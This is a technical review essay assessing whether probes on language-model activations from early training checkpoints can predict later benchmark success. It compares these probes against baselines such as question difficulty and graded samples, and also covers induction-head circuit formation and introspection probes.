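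Both baselines are weaker than they could be. The loss baseline uses only how well the model predicts the prompt. The linear baseline fits a regression at every layer and averages the results instead of choosing a good layer, apparently without penalising large weights. It scores 0.471 on MATH, which is below chance, whereas the penalised, single-layer linear probe in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* scored 0.845 on MATH problems for a different model. Liu and colleagues infer that the relation between activations and success is highly non-linear, but the failure of this baseline is poor evidence for that, because a better linear probe might close much of the gap.

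Most of the signal is available halfway through the network. A probe limited to the first 16 of the model's 32 layers averaged 0.773, and one limited to the first eight averaged 0.701. Probes that use fewer layers are also smaller networks, which may explain part of the difference.

### The same probe on later checkpoints

Liu and colleagues tested transfer by fitting a probe at one checkpoint, freezing it, and applying it to the later ones. The table compares the probe from step 200,000, about a seventh of the way through the main stage of pretraining, with probes fitted at each tested checkpoint.

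| Checkpoint tested | Probe from step 200,000 | Probe fitted at that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.735 | 0.749 |
| 600,000 | 0.752 | 0.777 |
| 800,000 | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.738 | 0.767 |
| 1,400,000 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| Final | 0.751 | not reported |

An old probe scores 0.01 to 0.03 lower than one fitted on the later checkpoint, and the gap grows little with time. On the 32-billion-parameter model, probes fitted between step 100,000 and step 600,000 scored between 0.747 and 0.769 at step 656,000. The gap was somewhat larger on Apertus, where a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.743 on the final checkpoint, compared with 0.786 for one fitted there.

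Probes also transferred within post-training, the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions or reason at length. For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, a probe from step 200 scored 0.795 at that step and 0.787 at step 1,200. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a probe from pretraining still works after the move to post-training, which may change the activations more.

A second kind of probe, which makes small trainable changes to the model's own weights, transferred poorly. Its score fell from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 on the final checkpoint. Liu and colleagues think the score fell because these changes suit the weights at one point in training and stop fitting as the weights drift.

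The result supports the claim that one probe can read both an early and a late version of the same model. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the relation between activations and success is an invariant property of the architecture. The score of 0.751 is not a forecast, because it depends on the final model's own activations.

Liu and colleagues could use the same materials to test a real forecast, but they do not report doing so. They could run the step-200,000 probe on the activations from step 200,000 for each test question, then compare its output with the final model's grades. If that also scored about 0.75, the later activations would not be improving the ranking.

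### How much is stable question difficulty?

A question that is hard for a model early in training is often still hard at the end. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 40 of the 100 questions in a benchmark, and a later one solves 60.

| | Solved later | Failed later |
|---|---|---|
| Solved early | 36 | 4 |
| Failed early | 24 | 36 |

The early grades can also serve as the prediction, with 1 for solved and 0 for failed. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one later success and one later failure. The success has the higher score in 36 × 36 = 1,296 of them, and the two tie in 1,008. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,296 + 504) / 2,400 = 0.75. The early grades therefore rank these questions about as well as the transferred probe ranked its own, but they predict failure on all 24 questions that the model learned to solve.

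Liu and colleagues do not compare their probe with earlier pass or fail labels on the same questions, or with a predictor that sees only the question text. Their test questions were new to the probe, so it can't have memorised grades, but it could have learned which kinds of question are hard. How much the probe adds to either baseline is therefore unknown.

Other studies suggest that earlier grades would be a strong baseline. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted whether each answer was correct from the pass rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and got an AUROC of 0.873 without using activations. All the attempts came from one finished model, so this result measures how well a pass rate predicts when the model hasn't changed.

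Results usually change on only a minority of questions between checkpoints. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) compared two checkpoints of a model that writes code for hardware design. Pass rates changed markedly on nearly 15% of problems, with as many getting worse as getting better. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), the final checkpoint of a fine-tuning run answered 152 school word problems correctly with valid reasoning, and the model had already done so on about 147 of them four checkpoints earlier. Both comparisons cover short stretches late in training, and more questions would change over most of a pretraining run.

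A developer could also estimate question difficulty from other models' results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fits item response models to the results of 102 language models, then uses them to evaluate the checkpoints of six models excluded from the fit. These difficulty estimates don't require earlier grades from the model in training, and a useful probe should outperform them too.

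Liu and colleagues say that developers can train the probe directly on the evaluation questions, since it only has to transfer between checkpoints. This makes these baselines more important, because a probe trained that way could memorise each question's early success rate and output it at every later checkpoint. Its AUROC would look respectable even if it never detected a change between checkpoints.

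A stricter test would compare only questions with the same success rate at the earlier checkpoint. In the example above, the old grades score exactly 0.5 on the 60 questions that the early checkpoint failed. A probe that scored higher on those 60 would add information that the old grades lack.

### A good ranking at the wrong level

In the noise test mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues added noise to the weights of the step-800,000 checkpoint twice, first at 10% and then at 20% of the weights' typical size.

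| Checkpoint | Actual average | Predicted average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| 10% noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| 20% noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

At the higher noise level, performance fell by 21 percentage points and the probe's prediction fell by six. At the lower level, they fell by 3.9 and 1.2 points. The predicted drop was therefore about 30% of the actual drop at both levels, while the probe's ranking of the questions barely worsened.

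Stable difficulty would explain most of this pattern. A predictor that knew only which questions are hard would keep its ranking after the damage and predict no fall at all. Since the prediction did fall, the probe must detect something about the state of the model, but too little to estimate its performance. (The two kinds of figure also weight the benchmarks differently. MMLU supplies about 80% of the questions in the averages but only a sixth of the AUROC.)

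Liu and colleagues propose using the probe as a low-compute warning of serious damage to the model. This might work, but a developer would first need to know how much the probe's prediction varies when the model is undamaged.

The level of the probe's predictions also drifts in ordinary training. On Apertus, the squared error of the probe from step 400,000 rose from 0.080 at that step to 0.138 on the final checkpoint. A probe fitted on the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109 there, so about half of the increase would have occurred even with a new probe. The remaining 0.029 comes from using the old probe. If a constant offset caused all of it, the old probe's predictions would be off by √0.029, or about 17 percentage points. But some of it must come from worse ranking, since the AUROC also fell.

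*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar result for probes used as safety filters. After a model update, refitting the probe typically changed its AUROC by no more than 0.01, but the old cutoff no longer gave the intended rate of false alarms. A simple adjustment may partly fix this. In an experiment on compressed models that the paper cites, re-centring a frozen probe's inputs on the new model's average activations restored most of the lost detections.

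Other probes lose accuracy as well as calibration. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used prompts that list word pairs and then ask for one word's partner. They fitted a probe to read the right partner from the activations of an OLMo 3 base model, then followed the model through reinforcement learning on code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When probes were refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792, so about half of the loss came from the original probe being out of date.

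A developer could correct the level by grading a small sample of answers at each checkpoint. Liu and colleagues treat this as a rival to the probe. They assume 50 rounds of evaluation and compare the probe with grading 2% of the questions in each round, which would take similar effort. On MMLU, the probe's estimate of the average was off by 1.6 points and the sample's by 3.2. The comparison is unfair to sampling on the small benchmarks, because 2% of HumanEval is about one problem and a developer could easily grade all 64. A developer could also combine the two methods, using a graded sample to set the level and the probe to rank the questions.

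Preparing the probe for the 7-billion-parameter base model took 5.9 hours of grading and 2.5 hours of training. Each later round saved about 44 minutes, so the time saved exceeds the preparation time after 12 rounds, assuming nobody has to refit the probe.

### Finding a circuit early

Researchers can also look for a known mechanism at an early checkpoint and check whether the finished model uses the same parts, instead of carrying a fitted probe forward. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) applies this method to induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu screened the heads on text that was random except for a repeated pair of tokens. A head passed if, when the pair's first token appeared again, the head attended to the token after the earlier appearance at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions.

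| Model | Heads in final circuit | Training tokens when at least 67% were present | Share of training | Overlap of first and final circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 6 billion | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 41 billion | 0.8% | 0.29 |

These circuits are tiny, so 67% means two of three heads. For OLMoE it should mean three of four, although Xu also describes that milestone as two of four. In OLMo, the last of the three heads passed the screen only at the final checkpoint.

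The 67% figure also relies on hindsight, because it counts how many of the final heads were already present early and ignores heads that passed the screen early but later dropped out. The overlap in the last column accounts for both, since it divides the number of heads found at both times by the number found at either time. For example, if five heads passed early, four passed at the end, and two of them were the same, the overlap would be 2/7, or about 0.29. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to three times or less, which nobody could have predicted from the early checkpoint alone.

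Xu disabled some of these heads to see whether they still affected accuracy. In Pythia, removing the heads that later stopped passing the screen lowered accuracy on repeated pairs by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint and had no effect at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that attend to the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMoE, removing one former induction head still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop given that the full model scored only 4% to 5% on this artificial test. That head had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, a step that induction needs but the screen doesn't measure.

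So the ability to copy lasts while the heads that perform it change. A measure tied to particular heads can become outdated even though the model keeps the capability. Screening every head again would avoid this problem. Each model in this study comes from a single training run, so another run might lose different heads or fewer of them. Finding the circuit early is also little help in predicting later benchmark scores, because all three models have most of it within the first 2% of training, regardless of what they learn later.

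### Answers that a probe can read and the model doesn't give

The gap between probe and model might forecast the model's improvement if the model later learns to use answers that the probe can already read. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked this gap through the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, using 400 prompts with six word pairs each. In the table, "low probability" means that the model gave the right word a probability below one-sixth, the share it would get if the model spread its probability evenly over the six candidates.

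| Training step | Model wrong | Of these, probe right | Probe right and low probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 | 64 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 | 64 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 | 134 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 | 147 |

The probe was right on 23% of the model's errors at step 1,000 and on 83% at the end of training. The model improved much less over the same period.

A low score for the right word doesn't establish that the model encodes these answers but fails to use them. Suppose a model must choose between A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always picks A, but anyone who saw both scores could work out the right answer every time. The information has therefore reached the output, and only the final choice is wrong.

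Ravulapalli and Chadha tested for this by training one decoder on the model's final activation and another on its scores for all 25 possible words. On 193 errors at the last checkpoint, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, so the activations showed no advantage. But guessing among the six words in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time, and each decoder had only 20 training examples per word, so this test could hardly have detected a difference in either direction. The more successful probes used earlier layers, where the answer was much easier to read than at the final layer.

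Pushing the activations gives clearer evidence that the model can respond to this information. At step 8,000, a push towards the correct word fixed 239 of 298 errors, while a push towards the probe's choice fixed 56 and a random push fixed 12. At the last checkpoint, these pushes fixed 241, 174 and 21 of 271 errors, respectively. A push could therefore steer the model to the right answer early in training, well before the probe was good at finding it. But a successful push doesn't show that the model uses the same direction without one.

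The evidence that the probe gives an early warning is weak. In a separate version of the experiment that covered every public checkpoint, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972 and the model's accuracy reached 0.610. But the model's accuracy began to rise only about 15% later in training than the probe's, with a confidence interval from 21% earlier to 63% later. The probe's accuracy was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so we don't know when it began to rise.

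Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a larger gap in OLMo 3 32B. They gave the model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations for one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. They also used a linear probe to predict the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. The first three rows below are for vectors added at layer 0.

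| Checkpoint | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | not reported |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, vector added at layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The model's 11.1% is what guessing would give. At layer 0, an early gap between probe and model closed by the end of training, as it should if the probe predicts later performance. At layer 6, the gap was still large when training ended. So a model won't necessarily catch up with a probe that is far ahead of it.

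Factors other than hidden knowledge also explain part of the gap. The probe scored well above chance even on an untrained network, because the architecture alone carries traces of the added vector to later tokens. The probe also learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model got none and had to understand the question. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model may not have been able to follow the instructions. Rubin and colleagues also chose the layer-0 setting after looking at the results, because the finished model answered best there.

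*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found a similar sequence of events in OLMo 2 7B. After 17 billion tokens, the model picked the right fact from a prompt 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing among four options. But the order in which the prompt mentioned the facts already explained 29% of the variance in the model's activations.

### Forecasts from earlier activations alone

Almost no published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to predict a model's later benchmark score using only activations from an earlier checkpoint. Howe forecasts when copying will appear, not how well a model will score. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that the geometry of activations in OLMo 2 and Pythia goes through distinct phases even while the loss falls steadily, and that these changes correlate with benchmark performance. This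 correlation doesn't show that the geometry at one checkpoint predicts the score at a later one.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* comes closest. It found that activations collapse and recover long before Pythia-2.8B learns logical deduction. As predicted, it found no such lead on seven standard benchmarks, which count as easy for models of this size. The depth of the collapse also barely depends on the model. For six of the seven benchmarks, the lowest value in Pythia-2.8B was within 22% of the lowest value in a model with 160 million parameters. A measure that varies so little between models so different in size is unlikely to predict which will score higher.

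Duan's study of post-training suggests that an activation-based forecast would have to beat a forecast based on an existing training run from the same base model. For problems that the base model rarely solved, improvement in the existing run was the best predictor of how much a new run would improve performance on each problem. Across two base models, improvements in a single existing run correlated with those in the new run at 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the signals available before training combined. The correlations between runs are inflated because both runs' improvements were measured from the same estimate of the starting pass rate. With separate estimates, they were 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than the 0.28 and 0.21 for the best signal available before training.

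Duan's results also give a reason to try activations as predictors. Improvements in the two base models correlated at only 0.25, and labels for topic, number of steps and similar features captured just 2% of the predictable variation. What a model learns seems to depend much more on the model than on how the problem looks, so a predictor based on question text should do badly. The base model's activations might contain some of the missing information, but Duan did not test them.
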